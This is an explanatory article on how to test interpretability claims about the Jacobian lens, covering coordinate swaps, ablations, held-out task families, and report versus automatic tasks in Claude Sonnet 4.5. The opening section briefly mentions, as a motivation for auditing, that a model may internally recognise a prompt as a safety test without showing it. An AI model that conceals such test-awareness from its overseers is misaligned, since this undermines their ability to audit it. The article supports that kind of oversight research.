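# Testing interpretability claims with held-out tasks: report, automatic, ambiguous and out-of-distribution prompts

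## What is being tested when an interpretability claim is tested?

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets the model's billions of numerical parameters, and nobody records what each one is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out after training. They examine the vectors that a model computes between input and output and make claims about them, such as that one vector encodes the language of a passage or that another encodes the rhyme word for a line the model has not yet written. Some researchers want these claims in order to understand how models work, while others want them for auditing, because a model can internally represent a prompt as a safety test without any sign of this in its answer.

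These claims are easier to make than to check. An internal state has thousands of dimensions, and researchers usually have a fair idea of what they should find in it, so a flexible enough method will tend to find it. The usual scientific remedy is to test the claim on material that played no part in producing it. In interpretability, that means using held-out tasks, which are prompts that researchers did not use to fit the method, choose its settings or form the claim. The last condition is the easiest to break, because a prompt that was not used for fitting may still have given a researcher the idea for the claim.

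Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in July 2026. The method suits this kind of testing well because they also made an unusually specific claim: some tasks depend on the content the lens reads out, while others that need the same information do not.

### One prompt and three claims

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". To do this, it must infer that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Information that the model must infer because the prompt does not state it is called a latent fact. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied the J-lens to the model's state partway through this prompt, and the resulting list of words included "spider". This list is an example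 of a readout, which is whatever an interpretability method gives as the content of an internal state.

People draw three conclusions from a readout like this one, often without separating them. The weakest is that the concept is present, meaning that the right tool can recover "spider" from the model's state. Researchers also test for presence with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's internal vectors. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept a successful probe as evidence that a property is present, but not that the model relies on it. A layer may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A failed probe does not prove absence either, since the information may be in a format that the probe cannot decode.

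A stronger claim is that the model uses the concept to reach its answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares an unused representation to a scoreboard, which tracks the game without affecting it. Observation alone can't show whether a representation is used. Researchers need an intervention, which means deliberately changing the model's internal state to see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

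An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. If researchers remove a piece of information and the behaviour stays the same, the model may still have been using that information. Barez and colleagues point out that a redundant copy or another pathway can preserve the behaviour. The intervention may also have been too weak. A null result therefore means little without a positive control, a condition in which the same intervention has its expected effect.

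The strongest conclusion is that the method will generalise to new prompts, where it will again find the concepts that matter and those concepts will again play a causal role. This is a claim about a population of prompts, so the single spider example provides little evidence about it. An auditor needs the claim to hold, because auditors apply the lens to transcripts where nobody knows the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, requires much the same three things of anyone who claims to have found a representation: a way to identify it, evidence that it plays a causal role, and evidence that it is used across different contexts and operations. It adds that a list containing "spider" looks convincing because we already know the intended answer.

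Evidence for one of these claims gives only limited support to the next. In some of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a concept appears in the readout but changing it does not affect performance on the task, and their swaps work far better for some kinds of concept than for others.

### Reading and changing the residual stream

Readouts and interventions both act on the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes a prompt through a stack of layers and keeps a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, at each token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. We write h_ℓ,t for its value at layer ℓ and position t, or h_ℓ where the position does not matter.

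At the start, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. Attention blocks then bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward blocks (MLPs) transform each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

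A researcher can stop this process at layer ℓ, copy h_ℓ and try to decode it, which gives a readout. The researcher can also overwrite h_ℓ with an altered vector and let the remaining layers run on it. The simplest such change is steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen direction v, so that h_ℓ becomes h_ℓ + αv. Ablation removes a component, for example by subtracting the projection of h_ℓ onto v.

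The logit lens is the simplest decoder. It sends the halfway vector straight through the model's own final step:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The output is what the model would predict if every layer after ℓ contributed nothing. This works quite well for late layers but tends to produce gibberish for earlier ones, because they do not store information in the coordinates that W_U decodes.

### The Jacobian lens, step by step

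The J-lens corrects for that mismatch. Adding a small vector δ to h_ℓ,t on a single prompt shifts the final-layer vector at every position t′ from t onward. If δ is small enough, the shift at t′ is very nearly the matrix of partial derivatives ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t multiplied by δ. This matrix is the Jacobian that the lens is named after.

One Jacobian describes one context. A nudge towards "spider" might raise the score of "8" in a question about legs and of "silk" in a question about webs. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the part that is common to all contexts, a general readiness to say the word at some point, so they took an average:

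J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

The prompts were a thousand samples of text resembling the material on which models train. The result is one square matrix per layer, with as many rows as the residual stream has dimensions. Anthropic's code release, *jacobian-lens*, gives the length of each sample as 128 tokens and describes a lens made from about 100 of them as already usable. To read a state, one applies the matrix and then the model's usual final step:

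lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

J_ℓ stands in for all the remaining layers. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words that the state h_ℓ would, on average over many contexts, make the model more likely to output now or later. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream, called the J-lens vector of the corresponding vocabulary token. Up to normalisation, the score of "spider" is the inner product of h_ℓ with the "spider" vector, so a researcher can also use a single row to detect a single concept.

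*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) observes that a Jacobian averaged over prompts is informative only where the Jacobians of individual prompts agree, because elsewhere they cancel. One of the models it tests, Ouro-2.6B, runs a text through the same 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the end of the final pass returned punctuation throughout the first three passes, but lenses aimed at the end of each separate pass found meaningful content from the second pass on. When a lens finds no meaningful content, the model may therefore still contain content that the lens cannot detect.

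The J-lens vectors also supply the intervention that replaced "spider" with "ant", the coordinate swap. Let v_s be the vector of the source concept and v_t that of the target, and let V be the matrix with these two as its columns. The swap first measures how much of each concept the state contains, using the pseudoinverse V⁺:

c = V⁺ h

It then exchanges the two entries of c, an operation written σ(c), and puts the result back:

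h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

An invented example shows why the pseudoinverse is needed. Suppose both vectors have length 1, their inner product is 0.5, and the state is 3v_s + 0.5v_t plus a remainder at right angles to both. A plain inner product with v_t would give 2, four times the true strength of "ant", because it also includes the part of "spider" that points in the same direction. The pseudoinverse recovers the true strengths, 3 and 0.5. After the swap, the state is 0.5v_s + 3v_t plus the same remainder. Only the two strengths have been changed, so any change in the answer starts with them. In the spider experiment, the researchers made this swap at every token position. In some experiments, they also doubled its strength.

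Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space at a given layer as the set of states that can be written as a combination of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative coefficients, where k is usually 25 or less. These two restrictions matter because a model's vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together can span the whole stream. Without the restrictions, almost any state could be written in terms of them in many ways. The J-space component of a state is the nearest point in the J-space, which an algorithm called gradient pursuit finds approximately. In the researchers' measurements, this component never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance of the model's states.

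The J-space is not an ordinary vector space, because the sum of two of its points can lie outside it. It is also not a range of layers, although Barez and colleagues use the name for the band of middle layers in which the lens works best. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, also distinguishes the J-space from the space the model actually uses for thinking, which researchers hope the J-space approximates.

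A lens readout can differ from what the model represents for several known reasons. The lens has one vector per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" can show up only as two separate words. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are bound together. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top words. A test on a new prompt may fail for any of these reasons, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the concept.

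### Why the choice of lens changes the test

The logit lens is the J-lens with J_ℓ set to the identity matrix. The tuned lens, an older refinement, also places a correction in front of W_U, but it learns the correction. Its builders fit a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ for every layer, so that

softmax(W_U(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

comes as close as possible to the model's final output distribution. That objective rewards an early guess at the answer. On the spider prompt, the best a tuned lens could do by its own standard is to show "8" at every layer, and "spider" would count as an error. Gurnee and colleagues did find that it tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. They found the logit lens more useful for this purpose, and credit it with much of the structure that the J-lens finds, somewhat less reliably and mostly in later layers.

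*J-Space* compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, after which anatomical words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

A fair test has to take these differences of purpose into account. *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scored the two lenses on 60 held-out prompts by whether they recovered the model's own next token, and the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, used another small model and scored the lenses by how highly they ranked a target word, which was often an intermediate one. The J-lens did better on all six prompt sets,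 though barely on poetry (0.039 against 0.031). Different models may explain some of the disagreement. But the GPT-2 test measured agreement with the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues never offered as the purpose of the lens, so the J-lens's poor score is weak evidence about whether it finds "spider".

### Four kinds of prompt

A test prompt is useful if a particular false claim would fail on it, and different false claims need different prompts. The language of a passage is a convenient latent fact for illustrating this.

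A prompt might contain a paragraph of Spanish prose that never names its language. "What language is this passage in?" is a report task, because the answer states the latent fact itself. "Name a famous author who wrote in this language" requires the model to use the fact in a further step. Both are access tasks, in which the model must either state the latent fact or use it in some other way the prompt requires. These tasks can reveal when a method has found information that doesn't affect the model's answers. If a method finds "Spanish" in the model's state and researchers replace it with "French", but the model still answers "Spanish" and "Gabriel García Márquez", then either what the method found doesn't affect these answers or the intervention was too weak to change them.

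"Continue this passage" is an automatic task. The model needs the latent fact to write Spanish, but the prompt does not require it to state the fact or use it in a further step. "Automatic" describes the task here, not how the model does it. Such tasks guard against stretching "this content matters for some answers" into "everything the model does with Spanish depends on this content". Without them, if a swap changed every answer about the passage, we could not tell whether it had replaced one specific piece of content or disrupted the model's processing of the whole passage. Gurnee and colleagues ran both access tasks and automatic tasks on the same passages. The swap changed answers on the access tasks, while the continuations stayed in Spanish.

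In both the Spanish paragraph and the spider example, everybody knows the right answer beforehand. A researcher who sees "Spanish" in a long list of words will pick it out and ignore the rest. An ambiguous prompt supports two or more readings, so the method has to predict which one the model will choose. For example, "Jeg har en bil" ("I have a car") is correct in both Danish and Norwegian. A model asked to name the language may give either answer, and a readout taken before it answers should predict which one for each prompt. A method that only echoes the input or lists every plausible reading will do no better than chance, and the researcher's expectations won't help either.

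Gurnee and colleagues created ambiguity in another way, by filling the blank in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a weighted mixture of the input vectors of two countries. This allows very fine control over how ambiguous the prompt is. But no user could type such an input, so the results may not carry over to ordinary ambiguous sentences.

Finally, an out-of-distribution prompt differs in some stated way from the prompts that researchers used to fit or tune the method. The J-lens comes from 128-token samples of general text, so a Spanish paragraph twenty thousand tokens into a coding agent's log differs in length and genre. A Welsh passage differs in language if the researchers chose their settings on widely spoken languages. Testing on such prompts can show that a regularity holds only for familiar kinds of text. This matters most for auditors, whose transcripts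 are seldom familiar. Researchers have to state the difference because every prompt is new in some respect, and showing that a method works on prompts a hundred times longer is a much stronger result than showing that it works on other prompts.

These kinds of prompt can overlap. A report task can use an ambiguous sentence, and report, automatic and ambiguous prompts can all be out of distribution. A held-out prompt can also be ordinary, if it is newly drawn from the same source as the other prompts.

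### Holding out families

Researchers usually hold out data by shuffling the prompts and setting some aside. This is often too lenient for interpretability claims because the prompts come in task families, which are groups that share a template, a latent fact or a required operation. For example, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" belongs to the same family as the equivalent prompt about the animal that makes honey. If a researcher has adjusted the layers and strength of a swap until it works on the first prompt, it will probably work on the second too.

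To test flexible use, Gurnee and colleagues took four categories of concept (countries, months, animals and number words) and wrote four question templates for each. The country templates included questions about the capital, the language and the continent. These questions form a grid, with countries down the side and templates along the top. A researcher might tune the swap on this grid and then want to know how far it generalises.

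If the researcher holds out single cells, such as the capital of France, the tuning data still includes other questions about France and the capitals of other countries, so success shows that the method can fill gaps. If the researcher holds out the whole column of capitals, the method is tested on a new operation, though with familiar countries. If the researcher holds out countries altogether and tunes on months and animals, both the concepts and the questions are new. Each test is stricter than the one before and supports a wider claim. In Gurnee and colleagues' results, swaps succeeded most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. A success rate obtained by tuning on nine-tenths of the country prompts and testing on the rest would therefore have been almost no evidence of how well swaps work for numbers.

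Holding out whole families of prompts also gives a more accurate count of the evidence. Prompts from the same family tend to succeed or fail together for shared reasons, such as a template that puts the latent fact at a convenient position or a concept that has a one-token name. Twelve successes on a single template are therefore closer to one observation than to twelve. One drawback is that researchers have to write many families and can't learn from the ones they hold out. They must also judge where one family ends and the next begins, and a loose enough definition of "new family" will make shuffled prompts look like a strict test.

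### The parts come from separate studies

No published suite appears to combine all four kinds of prompt. The J-lens code release includes prompt sets for replicating experiments and for evaluating lenses. *The Jacobian lens* uses six of the evaluation sets, named typo, order-ops, multihop, multilingual, association and poetry. They measure whether the right word rises in the readout, and none is labelled automatic, ambiguous or out-of-distribution in its name.

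The paper itself comes closest to testing one latent fact across the different kinds of task. Its experiments include access and automatic tasks on eight passages in different languages, similar tasks on eleven passages where the latent fact is the length of a line, and the blended country names, with sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences. But these are separate experiments with separate measures, and the latent fact is a language in the first, a number in the second and a country in the third. Nobody can therefore follow a single fact from the report task to the ambiguous prompt and see where the claim stops holding.

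Barez and colleagues describe other benchmarks, including RAVEL, which tests whether a method can locate the features of a given concept; AxBench, which tests how well methods steer a model towards a concept; and MIB, which offers standard tasks for judging proposed circuits and causal variables. The survey's own protocol begins with a behavioural test suite that has clear success criteria, and it asks for checks on unrelated control behaviours and on paraphrases of the same prompt. The control behaviours partly serve the same purpose as automatic tasks, but they are weaker in one respect, because an unrelated behaviour need not depend on the latent fact at all. For example, swapping "Spanish" for "French" without affecting a model's arithmetic is much easier than doing so without affecting its Spanish prose.

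## Do report tasks and automatic tasks depend on the same internal content?

Gurnee and colleagues ran the harder version of this check, in which the control behaviour does depend on the latent fact. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on each of eight passages in different languages. Three were naming the language (explicit report), using it in a further step, such as naming a famous author (flexible inference), and continuing the passage. For the fourth, anomaly detection, the researchers inserted a sentence in another language and asked the model whether the passage switched languages partway through.

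All four tasks require the model to represent the language in some form. If it uses the same internal content for all of them, changing that content should affect all four answers.

### Eight passages and a change of language

For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the "Spanish" and "French" coordinates at the question tokens but not at the passage tokens.

After the swap, the model reported that the Spanish passage was in French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author, gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still answered "Yes" when asked whether the passage switched languages. The inserted sentence was in French, so a model that took the rest of the passage to be French should have answered "No".

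Across all eight passages, the reports and inferences followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and anomaly detection hardly changed. Eight passages are too few to exclude a small effect on continuation, but the contrast is large. The readouts did not show this contrast, since the name of the language appeared in them about equally often in all four tasks. Someone who had only the readouts could reasonably have concluded that the model was using "Spanish" to write Spanish.

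*J-Space* takes the result to mean that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact. One supports ordinary language processing, and the other, which is the only one the swap disrupts, makes the fact available for report and reasoning.

### Using a fact without stating it

If strengthening the J-lens vector for "French" had changed only the model's report, the intervention might simply have made the model more likely to output the word "French".

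The inference questions make this explanation much less likely. The model never states the language when answering them. To answer "Victor Hugo", it has to look up an author for the swapped-in language, French, and to answer "franc", it has to look up a currency. The same swap produced the appropriate answer to each question, so the model was using the altered content as input to whatever operation the question required.

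The "French" vector might contain a little of "Hugo" and "franc", since these words turn up in similar texts, and this could explain why swapping it works. Gurnee and colleagues tested a version of this explanation on a separate set of two-step factual prompts like the spider example. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only because its vector already contained the answer, the swap should take effect at the same depth in the model as swapping the answer directly. It took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. They did not repeat this check on the language passages, but the result makes the explanation less plausible there too.

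The most informative comparison is between the "hello" task and the continuation task, because both require the model to produce words in the language of the passage. When the model was asked for the word for "hello", the swap made it write French, so the swap can make this model produce French words. It did not do so when the model was asked to continue the passage.

The model produces words in all four tasks, so the divide can't depend on whether it speaks. It can't depend on whether the model mentions the language either, because neither the author's name nor the continuation mentions it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the prompt specifies, and bypasses it when the operation is routine. They say they don't know how general this is. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent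 of the J-space, which would make the rule circular.

### Could the model have reread the passage?

The swap left the passage intact, and attention lets a transformer retrieve what it computed at any earlier position. A model writing the next sentence of a Spanish passage can identify the language from the passage and, after a few words, from its own output, so it doesn't need the question tokens for this.

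The report task is the positive control for this worry. The model had the same passage in its context when it was asked to name the language, and could have recovered "Spanish" from it, but it answered "French". This shows that the swap was strong enough to change an answer, that the researchers had chosen suitable layers and vectors, and that access to an intact passage does not by itself prevent the swap from taking effect.

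But the positive control doesn't show which token positions the model uses when it continues a passage, so the unchanged continuations have two possible explanations. The model may write Spanish using content outside the J-space, as Gurnee and colleagues conclude. Or it may use the J-space content at the passage tokens, which the swap didn't change, while the report and inference tasks use the content at the question tokens. If the second explanation is right, the tasks differ in which prompt positions they use, and all four could still depend on the same internal content.

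One could separate the two explanations by applying the swap at every token of the passage, the question and the model's output. If the model still continued in Spanish, the second explanation would be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues swapped at every position in the spider experiment, but did not do so for the language passages.

*JLence*, an independent reproduction on small open models, gives some reason to run this experiment. Its Spanish-to-French swap changed the reported language, as in the original, but unlike in the original, it also turned the continuation into fluent French in all three models tested. *JLence* attributes this difference to model size, since its largest model has about nine billion parameters and the original used a much larger one. But it specifies only the layers of the swap, not the token positions, so a difference in positions could also be responsible.

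Anomaly detection has another weakness, which swapping at more positions would not fix. The intervention exchanges two languages, so applying it everywhere would turn a Spanish passage with one French sentence into a French passage with one Spanish sentence, and the right answer would still be "Yes". The swap can change the answer only if the model keeps a summary such as "this passage is in Spanish" at the question tokens and compares the odd sentence with it. It seems at least as likely that the model notices the change of language while it reads, in which case we should expect "Yes" whether or not the J-space is involved. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" throughout, but not the reverse, would be a better test because it would remove the contrast that the question is about. Most of the evidence for an automatic route in this experiment therefore comes from the continuations.

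### Counting characters

In the language experiment, the latent fact appeared in the readout even when the model seemed not to need it there. Gurnee and colleagues looked for an automatic task that leaves the readout empty, and found one in text with fixed-width lines. To break a line in the right place, a model has to track roughly how many characters the line contains, but it never has to state this number.

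They gave the model three tasks on eleven multi-line passages: continue the passage with the same line width, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number's name. The swap replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties, this time at every token position. The table shows the results for one passage.

| Task | Number words in the readout | Answer | Answer after the swap |
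|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks at about the right column | Unchanged |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern. Number words almost never appeared in the readout when the model was only continuing the text. They were fairly common when it had to state the count, and most common when it had to find the first letter. The answers to both questions reliably followed the swap, but the line breaks did not.

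The first-letter question plays the same role here as the famous author did for language. The model never outputs a number, yet numbers fill more of the readout than in any other task, presumably because the model has to keep the count available while it does something further with it. But one letter is a crude measurement. "S" fits every number in the sixties, as well as seven and seventy, so we learn that the answer moved in the right direction but little about how precisely.

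The stated count is more informative, though slightly off. An exact swap would have changed 46 to 66, but the model's answer was 65. The count in the readout seems to be imprecise even before the swap. In a related experiment, the researchers had the model count characters silently, and at the end of a 40-character line the readout included "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". The position totals in the table are similarly imprecise because they include any two-digit number or number word, whether or not it is correct. The swap partly compensates for this, since it altered only the counts in the forties and the answers changed accordingly.

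### Was there anything to swap?

This swap covered every position, so the passage had no untouched "forty-six" left for the model to use. That seems to address the main worry about the language experiment, but it raises another.

If the state contains hardly any "forty-six" or "sixty-six", swapping their strengths changes hardly anything, and the line will break where it would have anyway. The swap may have altered the state a little, because a number can be missing from the top three words of a readout and still have a nonzero strength. But the unchanged line breaks add little evidence beyond the numbers' absence from the readout.

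The strongest evidence for an automatic route would be a task in which the relevant content is clearly present in the readout, the researchers change it everywhere, and the behaviour stays the same. Neither experiment fully meets these conditions. In the language passages, the readout had plenty of relevant content, but the researchers swapped only part of it. In the line-length passages, they swapped all of it, but the readout contained almost none during continuation.

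The model must have had the count in some form to break the lines correctly, so the line-length result depends on what an empty readout means. One possibility favours Gurnee and colleagues. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that using one consistent direction for a concept is useful when many circuits need to read it, but less useful when one circuit produces the concept and only one other uses it. A running count used only to place line breaks could well be of the second kind. In that case, the J-lens finds no number because the model has not made it generally available, as the theory predicts.

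The other possibility is that the count is generally available but number-word vectors detect it poorly. According to the same review, models probably have a direction for a number like twenty-two even when their vocabulary splits it into separate digits, and the J-lens would have no vector for such a direction. In Gurnee and colleagues' test of flexible use, ordinary-strength swaps failed on all 48 trials with number words but succeeded on 42 of 48 with countries. They suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of them may not line up with the vectors for number words.

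*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more general reason for caution. It argues that the lens preferentially picks out "coherent" features, which are roughly directions along which a small change grows consistently as it passes through the model. The paper takes no position on whether these features form a workspace. If its argument is right, a readout can be empty because the model stores the content along a less coherent direction. A count that matters only near the ends of lines might be stored this way.

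In the two question tasks, the same number vectors detected the count in the same passages and the same swap changed it, so the vectors do capture line lengths in at least some form. These tasks don't establish that the vectors would also detect the count in whatever form the model uses for line breaks. Establishing that would require an intervention that does move the line breaks. If researchers could identify the running count by another method, change it, and see the lines break early while the stated count stayed at 46, they would have shown that the line breaks and the stated count can each be changed without the other. The experiment has no such condition, so the failure to move the line breaks has no positive control of its own.

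### What a question brings into the readout

In the line-length experiment, the model's instructions determined whether the count reached the readout. Gurnee and colleagues found the same effect in a simpler experiment with paired questions. They put one of two questions before the same passage, asking the model either for the next word or for a property that the next word depends on, such as its part of speech. They counted the positions in the passage where the property's name was among the top ten words of the readout. Because the passage was identical, any difference had to come from the question.

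In one example, the grammar of the passage called for an adjective. When the model had to predict the next word, it predicted the adjective "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared anywhere in the readout. When it had to name the part of speech, adjective-related words appeared at three positions. For a passage set in the past, "past" appeared in the readout when the model was asked when the events took place, but never when it was continuing the passage. The researchers give four more examples, on British versus American spelling, register, tone and grammatical number. In each, the name of the property appeared at several positions when the model was asked to name it, and at few or none when the model was continuing the passage. The predicted words still had the right property every time, for instance "colour" after a passage with British spelling.

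This experiment included no swap, so it is evidence about when a label appears, not whether the model uses it. Priming is another possible problem, because a question about parts of speech brings grammatical vocabulary into the prompt, which might raise "adjective" in the readout by association. In a different experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept put it into the J-space nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. The naming questions don't contain the answer, so the priming would have to be indirect. Adding a third question that mentions parts of speech but asks only for the next word could test for this.

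The experiment avoids one difficulty with the line-length result, because for some of these properties the researchers have a second instrument that detects the property when the lens does not. They trained probes for verb tense, part of speech, capitalisation and programming language, and removed each probe's J-space component so that it measured only what lay outside J-space. They used 24 texts for each property. A sentence that really was in the past tense raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the list of words in the readout. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, the label typically rose by several standard deviations and the probe hardly moved.

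The probe shows that the model can have information about tense even when the readout for tense is empty, so we don't have to infer this from the model's behaviour alone. The probe shows only that the information is present, but that is enough to establish that the model can represent a fact without representing its label, as the idea of two routes requires.

### Removing the strongest words

These experiments each examine one concept at a time, in passages the researchers picked for the purpose. To test more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the leading contents of the J-space and measured how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still do fourteen tasks.

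At each token position, and at each layer within a chosen band, they found the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors and removed the state's projection onto each of them. They left a word's direction alone if the word was among the ten most likely next tokens in an ordinary run of the model. Otherwise, the ablation would have removed words the model was about to say, and any damage could have been damage to its speech. They used three strengths of ablation, light, medium and heavy, which covered different ranges of layers.

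Two-step factual questions served as the positive control because the swap experiments had already shown that the model uses J-space content to answer them. The model normally gets nearly all of them right, but heavy ablation brought its accuracy close to zero. The same ablation had a much smaller effect on the model's predictions at most positions in ordinary text.

Performance on five of the fourteen tasks barely fell, even under heavy ablation. These were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects), SQuAD (copying the answer to a question out of a given passage), judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, classifying sentiment, and picking the odd one out. The ablated model did much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model without ablation, on seven others: two-step questions, trivia questions, analogies, summarising, translation, decoding a Caesar cipher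 and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks used the same set of school mathematics problems, and the model did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that when the model writes down the intermediate steps, it doesn't have to hold them in the J-space.

The format of the answer comes close to explaining which tasks failed. In all five surviving tasks, the model picks an option, assigns a label or copies words from the prompt. In all seven failing tasks, it has to produce an answer that the prompt doesn't supply. Trivia questions failed even though the researchers elsewhere count one-step factual recall as an automatic task. MMLU also requires a good deal of recall but survived, and the obvious difference is that it lists the right answer among the options. Difficulty does not explain the results, because MMLU is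 a demanding exam, while translation, which collapsed, is routine for a model of this size.

The mathematics results count against this alternative, since performance was more robust there even though writing out a solution means producing a lot of text that the prompt doesn't supply. A direct test would be to repeat the ablation with four answer options for each trivia question and each two-step question. If the model still failed the two-step questions but recovered on the trivia questions, that would favour the distinction between flexible and automatic processing over one based on format.

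Sentiment classification is a report task by the definition used here, because the answer states a latent fact, the sentiment of the review. Report depended on the J-space in the language experiment, but sentiment classification survives the ablation. This is probably in part because the ablation spares the model's ten most likely next tokens. When the model is about to answer "positive", that word is among those ten, so it is spared at the position where it matters most. The researchers introduced this exception to study reasoning separately from report, so the battery provides little evidence about whether report needs the J-space.

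The tasks that survived the ablation are null results, and they need the same scrutiny as the unchanged continuations. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, we should expect this kind of ablation to remove only a fraction of a concept, because J-lens vectors are noisy approximations to the directions the model uses. A surviving task may therefore be using the content that remains. The ablation removes enough to ruin two-step reasoning, but a less fragile task might need less of the same content. Researchers can't settle the question simply by removing more. *J-Space* notes that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can damage the model's coherence, and an incoherent model could fail a task whether or not the task depends on the removed content.

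Removing any ten directions might do some harm, so the natural control is to remove random ones. Gurnee and colleagues ran this control for the two-step questions and for ordinary text, over the medium range of layers. For the battery as a whole, they compared the damaged model with intact Haiku 4.5. This comparison gives a good sense of how large the damage is, but it can't show that the damage is specific to the J-space.

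### Neither side of the divide is uniform

The ablation on ordinary text also revealed something that the language experiment could not. Predicting the next word of a document is a pure continuation task, and most predictions hardly changed, but some changed a great deal. In the examples Gurnee and colleagues give, the right word depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the subject of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a quoted speech, or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluent and plausible text, but it used generic words that didn't reflect the inference.

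So continuing a text is not entirely automatic. In the language experiment, the researchers checked whether the model kept writing in Spanish, which may be the most automatic part of continuing a text. If the next sentence had required naming a national poet, the swap might well have led the model to name Victor Hugo.

Report tasks also differ from one another. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used 63 prompts that imply a concept without naming it. One describes a trip that included croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. One task was to name the country, and the other was to name a country the sentence was not about. The researchers removed the J-lens vector for France from either the early or the late part of the band of layers where the J-space has meaningful content.

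Removing the "France" vector from the late layers made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name the country or to avoid naming it. They take this to mean that the vector in those layers represents an intention to say the word. Removing it from the early layers hardly affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when told not to. As a control, they changed another country's vector by the same amount, which had a smaller effect.

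The model could name the country, which is a report task, without the early J-space content. Avoiding the country is harder without that content, even though a correct answer never mentions France. The report task is therefore weaker evidence that the model reasons with the content found with the lens, because much of the task's dependence on the J-space may be in the late layers, where removing "France" is close to stopping the model from saying the word. The tasks that ask for the author, the currency and the first letter are better evidence, because the swapped word is not the word the model has to say.

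## How can tasks be labelled before the result is known?

All these comparisons depend on someone deciding which tasks are automatic, and the results can easily influence that decision. Gurnee and colleagues call tasks "automatic" when they find them independent of the J-space, because many of these tasks resemble things people do without deliberate focus. They acknowledge that intuition doesn't always identify the right tasks, and suggest that independence from the J-space could itself be an operational definition of automaticity in a language model.

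### A prediction that cannot fail

Suppose researchers define automatic tasks operationally, as those on which intervening on the J-space barely changes the model's performance. The prediction that these interventions leave automatic tasks almost unchanged is then true by definition, whatever the model is like. If the model had continued the Spanish passage in French after the swap, continuation would have been labelled a flexible task, and the prediction would still have held.

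The definition also makes a task's label depend on the tool. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and it answered "Russian". The J-lens has no vector for "Tchaikovsky" because the name is more than one token long, and swapping the vectors for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the answer. The researchers then built the template lens, a variant that derives a vector for a whole word from the model's average state just before that word would appear. Swapping the two composers' template vectors changed the answer to "German". By the operational definition, the same question to the same model is automatic when tested with the J-lens and flexible when tested with the template lens.

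How automatic a task looks also depends on the strength of the intervention. In the test of flexible use, which had sixteen question templates, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength and 101 at double strength. At least 25 trials would therefore have looked more automatic at ordinary strength than at double strength.

Researchers could still use the definition to sort tasks by E and then test whether the tasks with low values share anything else, such as being learned earlier in training or needing fewer layers. Either hypothesis could turn out to be false. The reasoning becomes circular again only if they then cite the sorted list as evidence that the J-space isn't involved in automatic processing.

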